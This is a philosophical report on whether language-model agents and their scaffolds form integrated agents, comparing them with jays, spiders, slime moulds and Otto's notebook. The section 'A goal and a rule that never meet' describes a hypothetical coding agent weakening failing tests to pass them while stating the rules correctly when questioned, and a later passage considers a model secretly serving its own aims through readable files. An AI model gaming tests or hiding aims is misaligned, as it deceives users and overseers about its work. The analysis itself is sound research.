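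A human annotator got 38% right overall and 75% on familiar kinds of job, so many of the questions were hard for people too. Gemini models also helped to write the questions and check the answers, which may have favoured the winner. The models only had to choose a tool from a picture, whereas the crows that chose between a stick, a stone and a hook also had to carry the tool back and get the food out with it.

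## Goals and the integration of parts

A crow carries a stick back to a tube because it wants the meat inside, whereas a coding agent returns to a failing test because a program calls its model again with the user's request in the prompt. Both may succeed, but the crow's hunger arises in the same body as its memory and beak, while the request, the program and the model come from different people. Whether this makes the agent's goals any less its own depends on what a goal is and how closely an agent's parts must be integrated.

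### What keeps each system going

An animal's motives are often easy to guess. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating as reasonable guesses in most situations, and points out that researchers are much less sure about the goals of a language model. A jay's hunger rises without any instruction, falls as the bird eats, and affects which food it looks for. Learning adds further motives. In Lind's model of tool saving, a stone became valuable to the bird because it led to food.

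A coding agent uses separate parts to pursue a goal. A goal text such as "Fix the failing tests" describes the intended result, a loop keeps calling the model, and a stopping rule ends the loop. The loop would run just as well with a different goal text.

The stopping rule may have little to do with the goal either. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the same models in three scaffolds for coding agents, each allowing at most 300 calls per task. When the conversation grew too long, Claude Code and OpenCode shortened it, while mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, stopped. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 attempts at hard tasks failed in mini-SWE-agent because the conversation had outgrown the context window. None failed for that reason in OpenCode, although six ran out of time.

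The model's output can also end the loop, but failing agents seldom seem to give up early. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of coding agents, the typical failed run contained 1.6 to 2 times as much model output as the typical successful one. An animal that kept searching an empty cache would use up energy it needs to survive, whereas someone else pays for the computing when an agent keeps going.

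### Stored sentences as beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that sentences in an agent's files can function as beliefs, desires and plans. Their argument relies on functional roles, the parts that different states play in producing behaviour. The scaffold stores summaries of what the agent observes and includes them when it prompts the model for a plan, so the summaries work like beliefs. The same prompt includes the goal sentences, which work like desires. The resulting plan guides what the agent does.

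One example is Sam Moore, a character in the simulated town of Smallville, who started a day with the goal of running in a local election. He spent the day winning over the other residents, and by the end everyone was discussing his chances.

According to *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), stored sentences count as beliefs or desires because of the roles the architecture assigns them, not because of their wording. "The party is on Friday" would work like a belief in the file of observations and like a desire in the file of goals. A scaffold could even store the opposite of every goal and reverse it before each call to the language model, so that the stored sentence "prevent the party" would lead the agent to organise one.

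Several philosophical theories support this account. On one, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On another, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes good sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Smallville character who planned a Valentine's Day party meets both standards, since her many conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party. A theory on which desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure would probably exclude her, but they reject that theory, partly because a person could act from duty without enjoying it.

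Written goals may separate ends from means more cleanly than learning from rewards does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an AI system that learned to collect apples and avoid monsters in a simple game. It also collected shields, which protected it from the monsters, and kept collecting them after the monsters were gone. Animals can acquire similar attachments, as when a dog works for the sound of a clicker. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predict that an agent with the written goal of opening chests would collect only as many keys as it needed to open them. They did not test this prediction, which depends on how well the language model reasons.

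### Is a represented goal a desire?

The philosopher Butlin accepted in 2024 that the Smallville characters are agents but doubted that they have desires. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explain the objection with an imaginary person, Radioman, whom Quinn introduced in 1993. Radioman has a mental state that makes him turn on radios, but he sees no value in doing so, and the state is unconnected to anything else he cares about. The state has the simplest functional role of a desire, yet it doesn't seem to give him any reason to turn on a radio.

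Butlin therefore adds two requirements. The system must use its goals in practical reasoning, selecting actions by how well they serve those goals. It must also acquire and revise its goals through processes that tend to make them fit together. In an animal or a person, one reward system may shape many desires, and frustration may lead to revising those that conflict. The Smallville characters fail the second requirement because their designers fixed their goals. The scaffold had the model reflect on memories, but not on whether to keep the goals.

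In *Representation and Agency*, Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both to eat a lot and to keep the respect of friends. If the balance between these goals changes from moment to moment, one action will undo another, however cleverly the person plans each one. Shea therefore treats mechanisms that keep goals in a stable balance as one dimension of agency, and thinks engineers could build or train them into AI systems.

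Despite these objections, a stored goal can affect behavior, as the party goal clearly did. But if an engineer replaced it with the goal of stopping all parties, the scaffold would include the new sentence in its calls just as it included the old one. Old plans in the memory stream might interfere for a while, but the system has no other concerns that would count against the change. Changing what a jay wants is harder, because its preferences depend on its body and on years of learning.

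### Norms that come from staying alive

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set a stricter standard, which they call autonomous agency. Their example of a system that meets it is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

They require individuality, meaning that the system produces or maintains itself as something distinct from its surroundings. The bacterium's metabolism makes its own components and the membrane around them. They also require normativity, meaning that the system's own activity determines what is good or bad for it. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps the metabolism going, and poison is bad because it breaks it down. Finally, the system has to be the main source of its interactions with the environment, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. A patient is not acting when a nurse gives them what they need.

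The standard applies to habits as well as metabolism. Habits can form a network that sustains itself, and people act to maintain the identities that their habits create. For example, a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is partly preserving their life as a philosopher.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions. People build and maintain the models, and developers supply the measure of error used to train them. A model also has nothing at stake if its answer is wrong. On the third condition, a bare model only reacts to prompts, but a scaffold helps by letting the model's output shape later prompts. They compare the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to regain his lost agency. The comparison also shows the limits of notes, since Leonard already had a body and a life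 to return to.

The argument depends heavily on how agency is defined. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a theory of mind based on information processing can comfortably classify language models as agents. They support their own view by noting that a model can often find its mistakes if somebody asks, but does not notice them otherwise. This observation is weaker when the model runs in a loop. When the agent repaired auth.ts, it ran the tests and corrected the code without a person pointing out the error. Whoever wrote the tests still set the standard of success, so the loop gave the agent a way to detect failure but no stake in avoiding it.

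### What scaffolds do not cure

An agent without needs of its own might still be a single, stable agent over time. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that language-model agents reliably have even this stability. They trace the problem to four properties of the underlying model. It is stateless (it keeps no record from one call to the next), its output is partly random, small changes in wording can greatly change what it does, and everything it receives or does has to pass through language.

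They argue that scaffolds reduce these problems without eliminating them. A memory store, for example, is "just another form of context", because it adds text to the prompt without changing the model. It is also unclear whether two agents that use the same model and share some stored files are separate agents or two views of one system.

One reply is that the model's statelessness alone does not show that the agent fails to persist, because the whole system has a state. Perrier and Bennett's stronger point is that the model must reinterpret the stored text on every call, and may interpret it differently. They contrast this with a person, who persists no matter how anyone describes them.

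Only measurement can settle how serious this is, and they recommend it but do not carry it out. Liu and Han give some idea of the randomness: when they ran the same model in the same scaffold on the same hard tasks a second time, the outcome typically changed on about 13% of the tasks. That is a lot for a system that is supposed to be the same agent, although animals also vary from one trial to the next.

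### A goal and a rule that never meet

A stored goal can guide an action only if it reaches the model when the model chooses that action. The same is true of a stored rule. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, show that an agent may have both available over a short period but never at the same moment. In logical notation, where ◇ means "at some moment in the period" and ∧ means "and", the following holds:

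◇(p ∧ q) ⇒ ◇p ∧ ◇q

If the goal p and the rule q are present together at some moment, then each is present at some moment, but both can be present at different moments without ever being present together.

Suppose a user wants a coding agent to make all the tests pass, and the project has a rule against changing the tests. The rule matters because the easiest way to pass a test is often to weaken it. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, builds a new prompt for each call to the model and includes only the text that seems relevant.

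| Call | Goal in context window | Rule in context window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | The model summarises the project's rules, and the scaffold stores the summary |
| 2 | Yes | No | The model weakens a failing test so that it passes |
| 3 | No | Yes | The user asks about the rules, and the model states them correctly |
| 4 | Yes | No | The model weakens another test |

Perrier and Bennett propose two scores for detecting this. If each pair of neighbouring calls counts as a period, there are three periods: calls 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. Both the goal and the rule appear somewhere in every period, so the agent scores 3/3 for weak persistence. They never appear in the same call, so it scores 0/3 for strong persistence. An evaluator who only asked the agent about its goal and its rules would find nothing wrong.

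Adding retrieval can make this worse, because long retrieved passages may push a rule out of the context window. The window's size also limits how many instructions an agent can have available at once. If 6,000 tokens are free and each instruction needs at least 2,500, only two fit. This limit matters less for recent models, some of which can take in a million tokens, but a model may still fail to use text in its window.

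The simplest remedy is to put the rule in every prompt, as Claude Code does with its file of lasting rules. The scaffold could also reject any edit made without the rule in the prompt, or block all edits to test files. Blocking those edits would keep the agent within the rule even if the model had never received it. Perrier and Bennett prove that goals and rules can become separated in this way, but they do not measure how often this happens in real agents.

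### Four tests of integration

The disputes above concern different kinds of integration, and a system may have one kind without another. The four tests below are original to this report, not an established scale. Their results are rough because each test is a matter of degree.

| Test | Scrub jay | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Did one learning process shape the parts? | Largely | Only in part |
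| Are the parts available together when the system acts? | Yes, in at least one experiment | Depends on the prompt |
| Do the system's own needs set its priorities? | Yes | No |
| Would swapping a part require relearning? | Almost certainly | Sometimes |

A jay passes the first test, though not perfectly. What it finds when it searches a cache can affect its memory, its later choice of hiding place and its taste for a food, and Brea and colleagues' simulated birds learned in roughly this way. But the jay also has an evolved tendency to cache, which is present before it has learned anything. For a coding agent, by contrast, a developer trains the model, engineers write the scaffold, and a user supplies the goal. These processes overlap when developers train a model on records of agents at work.

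Clayton and Dickinson's jays are good evidence on the second test, because they had to combine their memory of both caches with their preference for fresh worms to choose the right side of the tray. The agent that repaired auth.ts also passes this test, since every prompt contained the whole conversation so far, but the agent that weakened the tests fails it.

The two systems differ most clearly on the third test. A jay's priorities change with its appetite. An agent may have a limit of 300 calls, but reaching it does the agent no harm, and the user can raise it.

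Training could give a model aims that nobody wrote into the goal text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a model that plans a party in a way that secretly serves its own aims. They think this unlikely because the model has no information that its output controls an agent, and because it could carry out a long plan only by writing it into files that people can read. The first reason does not apply to today's coding agents, whose prompts describe the tools they control. The second reason is stronger, although a plan in a readable file can still be hard to recognise. Even if a model had such aims, they would not be needs in Barandiaran and Almendros's sense unless the model's survival depended on them.

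The fourth test is partly hypothetical for a jay, since nobody can exchange its hippocampus for another bird's. A replacement would lack the jay's memories of its caches and would have developed with different connections. The test is practical for an agent, because a user can move a model to another scaffold in minutes and see whether it still works.

### Models that depend on their scaffold

Some models perform much worse after such a move. Liu and Han mention losses of up to 29 points, a figure from Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*. Thangarajah and colleagues tested models on 500 real software problems and compared four models further trained for coding with their base models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in each scaffold.

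| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

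The 29-point loss was for the Nebius model, which learned from records of agents working in OpenHands. It scored 49.7% there and 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. The table also shows a larger loss of 44 points for SWE-Lego in OpenCode, mostly because SWE-Lego wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read.

The base model behind Nebius also did worse in mini-SWE-agent, so the extra training does not explain the whole drop. It is fairer to compare how much training improved the score in each program. The gain was 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, so most of the improvement carried over to Claude Code but only about a quarter carried over to mini-SWE-agent. One weakness is that the OpenHands scores for the four trained models and the Qwen3-30B base model came from earlier reports, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other tests themselves.

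They suggest that the models had learned one scaffold's planning habits, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. As evidence, they trained a model on 576 successful repairs from Claude Code that each began with a written plan, and it improved in other scaffolds too. But having two of the trained models write a plan first raised their scores by only about two points, so the lack of a plan explains little of the loss.

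How a model is trained seems to affect how well it works with an unfamiliar scaffold. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested two versions of a model on such a scaffold. The version trained on records of another scaffold produced a valid submission in only 17.7% of cases. The version trained in the paper's artificial practice environments did so in 83.9%, even though it too had trained with a single scaffold.

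Varied training may also help. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its model works well across scaffolds and attributes this to training data with many kinds of tools and formats. Liu and Han's tests of the same model partly support the claim about performance. Based on their results for 445 tasks, any two scaffolds are unlikely to differ by more than about three points, but on the 45 hardest tasks OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Varied training is not always enough, however, since Nex-N1 was also trained on several formats and still lost 35 points in mini-SWE-agent.

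Narrow training makes an agent more integrated on the fourth test, because its model and scaffold no longer work well separately. That dependence is usually a drawback for users. It also shows that training in one setting can make parts fit closely together, even in an agent with no body or needs.

### Octopus arms

Animals are not perfectly integrated either. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca considers a widely used set of criteria for agency, which require a system to interact with its surroundings, act with some independence and adapt. An octopus's arms meet all three. If these criteria were sufficient, each arm would be an agent, and the octopus would be a collection of agents.

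Figà-Talamanca rejects this conclusion because an arm's behaviour makes sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. He thinks calling AI systems agents runs into a similar difficulty, and prefers to see them as supports for human activity. The octopus also shows that parts of one agent can be considerably independent. Other animals have less visible divisions. For example, the chimpanzees that could save a tool for later failed to use the same ability to save an object for exchange.

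A model and its scaffold may therefore form an agent even if they are only loosely connected. But the arms of an octopus feed one body and die if it starves, while a model and its scaffold have no common need of this kind. If a user deletes the scaffold, the same model can go on working in thousands of others.

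## Extended cognition: spider webs, notebooks and agent files

Defenders of extended cognition think an object's location is a bad reason to treat it as something an agent uses and not as part of the agent. They first argued this about people, and biologists have since made a similar case about spiders. The argument also bears on coding agents, whose files may be on a different computer from the model. An octopus's arm is attached to the octopus, so this separation might otherwise seem a good reason to treat the files differently, as things the agent uses.

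### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, and not only to move it into position. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They argue that the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking, and that the button does the same job.

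The general rule they draw from this, now known as the parity principle, is that something outside the head is part of the thinking if it does work that would count as thinking inside the head.

Their best-known example concerns memory. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to the same place. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what the memory does for Inga. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there instead, even if nothing inside his head were different.

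The less a case resembles Otto's, the less clearly his kind of note-taking involves a belief. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case. First, the notebook is constantly available, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. Second, he can easily access its contents. Third, he automatically endorses what he finds there. Fourth, he consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them.

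Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, objects that the story makes Inga's memory too much like a notebook, where items are stored until someone looks them up. Loader suggests treating remembering as something people do. The objection matters less for a language-model agent, whose memory store is a set of entries retrieved by search.

### The pencil and the mathematician

In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), Adams and Aizawa accept that cognition could extend beyond the brain and body, but argue that nobody has shown that it does. Their main objection, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, is that an object doesn't think just because it is coupled to someone who does. They illustrate this with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

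Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that one thing is part of another because the two are coupled, or causally connected. Nerves make muscles contract, for example, but they are not part of the muscles. Otto's notebook likewise affects his thinking, but Adams and Aizawa see no reason to conclude that it is part of his thinking.

They argue that settling the matter requires an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that it must involve non-derived content, which means representations that do not get their meaning from social convention. A stop sign means "stop" only because people have agreed that it does, and the ink in Otto's notebook also gets its meaning from convention. A thought about a tree, they say, needs no such agreement.

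In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark (2006) replies to Adams and Aizawa that much of the dispute comes from failures of communication. One of his counterexamples is a person who solves a problem by picturing overlapping circles. Convention determines what the overlap means, yet the picture is part of the person's thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that they never required every part of a cognitive process to have non-derived content. They add that a mental image of a conventional symbol may get its meaning differently from the symbol itself.

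The joke about the pencil is also a little unfair. No single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4, but neurons are part of a system that does, and a pencil could be too. Adams and Aizawa are still right that this claim about the pencil needs a positive argument. *Extended cognition and constitution* (2014) explores one based on how closely people integrate outside objects with their thinking, and on how scientists explain mechanisms by their parts.

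### Testing a spider and its web

The mutual manipulability test comes from work on mechanisms. Researchers change an outside part, such as a spider's web, and see whether cognition changes, then change cognition and see whether the outside part changes. If each changes in response to the other, the outside part belongs to the cognitive system.

Japyassú and Laland (2017), in *Extended spider cognition*, use the test to answer Adams and Aizawa, because a one-way influence fails it. For example, activity in a brain region increases the blood flow there, but Japyassú and Laland would not expect extra blood to increase the activity. Prey also fail the test, because a different kind of prey changes how a spider hunts, but a change in the spider's brain does not immediately change the prey around it.

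A web-building spider detects prey through vibrations in its web, and tighter threads transmit some vibrations better. Researchers shifted the supports of webs to tighten the threads leading to one area, and the spiders responded faster to vibrations from that area. When researchers let spiders get hungry, the spiders tightened the threads themselves and responded promptly even to small fruit flies. Spiders that found prey only on the horizontal threads also learned to pull those threads harder. Japyassú and Laland conclude that a spider's attention extends into its web, because thread tension helps determine, before any signal reaches the brain, which prey the spider responds to.

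The second case is web building. A spider first lays a temporary spiral and later adds a sticky one. It places each piece of sticky thread using the distances between threads already in the web and its memory of earlier distances. When researchers removed the temporary spiral from one sector, these cues conflicted, and the spider often ignored the nearest loop of sticky thread and relied on the distance it remembered. Changes to the spider's nervous system also affected the web. Laser damage to one part of the brain led to smaller, rounder and less regular webs. Amphetamine made the thread spacing irregular, while LSD led to unusually regular webs.

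The web also reduces how much the spider has to remember. Once it has attached a thread, it can forget the measurements, because the thread stays where it is. Japyassú and Laland imagine a spider that makes all the right movements but produces no silk, and so would have to remember its whole path to avoid covering the same ground twice. Birds that hide food cannot mark the place so openly, because other birds would steal the food.

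The experiment with movable supports is the most convincing evidence because the researchers changed the web and left the spider alone. The evidence from changing the spider is weaker, because hunger affects the whole animal, and a drug that made a spider's legs unsteady would change its web whether or not the web was part of its cognition. The result can also depend on which change researchers make. For example, extra blood may not increase brain activity, but cutting off the blood supply stops it. Adams and Aizawa could also reply that coupling in both directions doesn't make the web part of the spider's cognition.

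The test does exclude some things. Spiders have hairs that respond best to the air movements that flying prey make. As far as anyone knows, the spider's brain cannot adjust these hairs, so they fail the test even though they are part of the spider's body.

### A slime mould's trail

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei and no nervous system. It leaves a thick trail of slime as it crawls. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) placed slime moulds in a Y-shaped maze with the same food at the end of each arm. When one arm contained slime, 39 of 40 chose the other. When both arms contained slime, the slime moulds showed no preference but still went in.

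The researchers then put food behind a U-shaped barrier, so that heading straight for it led into a dead end. On clean jelly, 23 of 24 slime moulds reached the food within 120 hours. On jelly already coated with slime, which masked the slime mould's own trail, only 8 of 24 did. The slime moulds on coated jelly spent almost ten times as long crossing ground they had already covered. Reid reports in The Conversation's *The brainless slime mould that remembers where it's been* that reaching the food took an average of 57 hours on clean jelly and 75 on coated jelly. Without the barrier, the coating made no detectable difference, so it did not simply slow the slime moulds down or hide the food from them.

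The experiment covers only half of the mutual manipulability test. It shows that masking the trail changes how the slime mould moves, but the researchers did not alter the slime mould internally to see how the trail changed. The trail also records only where the slime mould has been, not what it found there. The slime mould has a second memory inside its body. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes how its tubes thicken near food, which leaves a record of the food's location.

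Some organisms are closely integrated with structures outside their bodies, so an agent's dependence on outside files does not by itself set it apart from living things. A bigger difference is where the structures come from. A spider makes its web from its own silk and adjusts it when hungry, so a spider and its web would score closer to a jay than to a coding agent on the four tests of integration. A model did not make its scaffold and gets no food from it.

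### Two kinds of memory file

To apply these tests to an agent, we have to decide which part of it corresponds to Otto, and the obvious candidate is the model. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the context window to working memory, the weights to long-term knowledge, and the scaffold's files to a notebook.

The verdict then depends on the file. The table compares the file of lasting rules that Claude Code's scaffold inserts into every request with the store in Khan and Lipizzi's trip-planning task. The first four rows cover Clark and Chalmers's conditions, and the last two cover the halves of the mutual manipulability test.

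| Question | File of lasting rules | Trip-planning store |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent consult it whenever it is relevant? | Yes, in every request | No, only once per run |
| Is access easy? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the agent endorse what it finds? | Usually | Yes, it used everything the search returned |
| Did the agent endorse the content earlier? | No, the user wrote it | Yes, if saving an entry counts |
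| Does changing the file change what the agent does? | Yes | Yes |
| Does changing the model's processing change the file? | Not unless the model can edit it | Yes |

The rules file meets the three conditions that Clark and Chalmers are sure about, but it fails the mutual manipulability test for much the same reason that a spider's hairs do. The trip store passes that test but fails the first condition. A file would meet all three conditions and pass the test if the model could write to it and the agent consulted it before every relevant action. Engineers can easily build such a file, so some memory files, though not all, are good candidates for parts of an agent.

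Adams and Aizawa's standard leads to a different conclusion because it requires cognition to involve non-derived content, meaning content that doesn't depend on convention. The text in either file gets its meaning from convention, as the writing in Otto's notebook does. It is an open question whether anything inside the model has non-derived content. If nothing does, then on their account the agent has no cognition for the file to be part of.

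Automatic endorsement also creates a practical difficulty. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically endorse what language models tell them, and concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Similarly, an agent should check its files if they may be out of date or if strangers can edit them, but the more carefully it checks, the less it resembles Otto, who trusts his notebook automatically.

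### Does retrieval speed decide the matter?

Khan and Lipizzi turn the parity principle into a limit on time. They ask how many times an agent can afford to consult its store during one step of reasoning:

f = β / (1 − β) × r / c

Here f is the number of lookups per step, β is the largest share of total time that memory may take up, r is the model's reasoning time per step, and c is the time per lookup. With β at 10% and r at one second, their measurements give the following results. The lookup times include computing the query's embedding.

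| Where the work happens | Time per lookup | Lookups per step |
|---|---|---|
| Store and embedding both local | 0.12 milliseconds | 953 |
| Local store, embedding over a network | 202 milliseconds | 0.55 |
| Cloud store, embedding over a network | 312 milliseconds | 0.36 |

An agent that has time for less than one lookup per step has to ration them. Khan and Lipizzi argue that a store can be part of the agent's working memory only if it is fast enough to avoid this. They estimate that people can consult their own working memory about 0.6 to 2 times per step, which is close to the threshold of one. Otto's notebook takes seconds to consult, so they classify it as extended long-term memory.

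Clark and Chalmers had already considered a slow connection. Inga's friend Lucy has a poor link between her biological memory and the rest of her brain, but they say she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can retrieve the information. Khan and Lipizzi can agree, because their claim is only about working memory. But then speed determines at most what kind of memory a store is, not whether it is part of an agent.

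Even for working memory, the boundary shifts easily with the time limit and the model's speed. If memory may take up half of the total time, the cloud store allows 3.2 lookups per step. If the model reasons for 30 seconds per step, the cloud store allows 10.7 lookups even with the original limit of 10%. Khan and Lipizzi accept that a slow store could be working memory for a slow enough thinker. It would follow, strangely, that a database could become part of an agent's working memory just because somebody switched to a slower model.

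The trip-planning agents rarely read their store even though it was fast, so Khan and Lipizzi do not count it as extended working memory. They attribute this partly to a lack of automatic endorsement. It is more naturally a failure of the first condition, since the agents used whatever the search returned but rarely searched. Khan and Lipizzi reserve the term for a "loop guard", in which the scaffold checks the store before every action to see whether the agent has already taken an equivalent one. Mainen, whose Library Theorem measures retrieval in pages instead of seconds, also found that an organised store does little to help a model that answers without reading it.

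Engineers already call the context window an agent's working memory because of the job it does. Khan and Lipizzi argue only that a fast store can do the same job, and they do not claim to have refuted Adams and Aizawa. Someone who rejects classifying things by the job they do can still accept all of Khan and Lipizzi's measurements.

### Who opens the notebook?

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Andy Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of Clark's publications into a database of 7,931 paragraphs. When a user asks a question, an app finds the 20 paragraphs most similar to it and adds them to the prompt for GPT-3.5, now an old model. When asked "Who is Otto?", GPT-3.5 commented on the Germanic origins of the name without these paragraphs, but correctly described Otto, the man with the notebook, when it had them.

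Smart and colleagues then ask whether the database is part of Digital Andy, as the notebook is supposed to be part of Otto. The database may be redundant. When they told GPT-3.5 to impersonate Clark, it identified Otto correctly without the database, so its weights must already have contained some of the information. They conclude that this does not matter as long as the model uses the retrieved text. Someone who can do a long multiplication in their head may still do it on paper, and the paper is then as much a part of the calculation as it would be for anyone else.

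Their second doubt, which they call the agency problem, is more serious. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum. In Digital Andy, the app runs the search before the model receives anything. The app also calls the model and collects its answer, so the model could just as well be an extension of the app. The paper concludes that Digital Andy probably does not qualify as an extended system, although a footnote says the authors disagree about how much this problem matters. According to the paper, systems in which the model itself requests a search avoid the problem.

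This conflicts with Khan and Lipizzi, who favour the loop guard because its scaffold checks the store before every action, whatever the model's output. By Smart and colleagues' standard that is a defect, and the trip-planning agent does better because its model requested the search. Many current agents fail this standard. Zhou and colleagues describe scaffolds that keep stored information up to date and select the relevant parts for the model to interpret. The model only has to recognise what is useful in a short selection, whereas Otto has to find the right page himself.

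The conflict disappears if Otto is compared to the whole agent instead of the model alone, because a search by the scaffold is then a search by the agent. But this assumes that the scaffold is part of the agent, which the comparison with Otto was supposed to establish.

### The planner

A to-do list that the model writes and updates passes the mutual manipulability test if editing the list also changes what the agent does. Older versions of Claude Code probably met this condition, since their models kept to the list even when they should have changed it. The models endorsed the list automatically, as Otto would follow an old address in his notebook after the museum had moved. Newer models can manage without a list, but that does not count against a list they do use, for the same reason that being able to multiply without paper did not count against the paper in the multiplication example.

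The case for a separate planning program is less clear. If the search for an affordable trip to Lisbon happened inside the model, most people would call it planning, so by the parity principle the program's search is part of the agent's planning. Clark and Chalmers would still want the agent to use the program regularly, since they doubt that consulting a guidebook once gives the reader a standing belief.

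The mutual manipulability test is harder to apply. A change in the model's processing changes the description the planning program receives, and so the plan it returns, but not how the program searches. A spider, by contrast, alters how its web transmits vibrations. The program therefore looks more like a service the agent uses, although parity alone would count it as part of the agent.

### The tool loop

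Clark and Chalmers's four conditions are about stored beliefs, so they hardly apply to the loop that runs tools and calls the model again. The parity principle doesn't clearly settle whether the loop is part of the thinking either. A brain process that only started the next step of thinking might count as part of the thinking, or only as something that keeps it going, like a heartbeat.

The loop easily passes the mutual manipulability test. A limit of two turns would have stopped the repair of auth.ts, and a model output without a tool call ends the loop. But the electricity supply might pass too, because cutting the power stops the model and heavier processing draws more power. Passing the test therefore does not show that the loop is cognitive.

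The loop is part of a language-model agent because without it there would be no agent for a memory file or a planner to extend. This dependence on the loop also limits Smart and colleagues' solution to the agency problem, since a model can generate a search request only after the loop has called the model.

### Otto was an agent already

In the cases of Otto, the spider and the slime mould, an organism already exists, and the argument is that its mind or memory extends further than people thought. Otto wanted to see the exhibition before he opened his notebook, and if he lost it, he would still have wishes and a body and could ask a passer-by for directions. A spider without a web can build one, and a slime mould starts to crawl before it has left a trail. Clark and Chalmers's conditions also require somebody who already exists, because somebody has to consult the notebook and endorse what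 it says. The conditions do not show that two things that are not agents can become an agent when somebody connects them.

Drawing on Clark and Chalmers, a defender could reply that perhaps a human mind is never complete without outside support, because people grow up surrounded by language and their brains develop in ways that rely on it. But an infant wants food and reaches for things before it knows any words. Japyassú and Laland similarly say that an animal's extended cognition cannot entirely replace its central cognition, because the animal would then lose its independence from its surroundings.

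A better reply is that agents are always made of parts that are not agents. A crow is an agent although none of its neurons is, and a model and a scaffold could form an agent in the same way. This may be true, but the argument doesn't depend on extended cognition, since it would work equally well if the model, the files and the loop all ran on a single chip. The parity principle answers the objection that the files are in the wrong place to count as parts, but it gives no reason to think that the whole is an agent. Adams and Aizawa's demand for an account of what makes something a cognitive agent is therefore more pressing here than it was for Otto, whom everyone already accepted as one.

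Otto's notebook and an agent's scaffold also differ in ownership. Constant, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Extended active inference*, distinguish offloading from uploading. A person who sticks a note on the front door as a reminder to buy milk is offloading a task. When almost everyone's phone stores their numbers, the surroundings have taken over the task for the whole population, which is uploading. Otto's notebook is offloading, since he wrote it for himself. A scaffold is more like the phone, because engineers build it once for many users and it keeps working after any one agent has stopped.

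### Scaffolded agents

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. A bacterium is a simple reproducer because it copies itself with its own machinery. An animal is a collective reproducer because it consists of cells that also reproduce. A virus is a scaffolded reproducer because it carries genetic information but needs a cell's machinery to copy it. By analogy, a scaffolded agent would achieve a goal using goal-directed machinery that is not its own.

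Using a tool is not enough to make someone a scaffolded agent. When a person uses a hammer, all the goal-directed machinery is in the person. A hitchhiker is a closer match, because they combine the journeys of drivers travelling for different reasons into one that no driver planned. But hitchhikers also have plenty of goal-directed machinery of their own, whereas a virus outside a cell does nothing.

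In a language-model agent, the goal text is the part most like a virus. "Fix the failing tests" does nothing by itself, but a model running in a loop will carry it out. The model fits the comparison less clearly. Its weights also do nothing until a scaffold calls the model, but the scaffold cannot choose an action without a model, so each supplies only part of the host's machinery.

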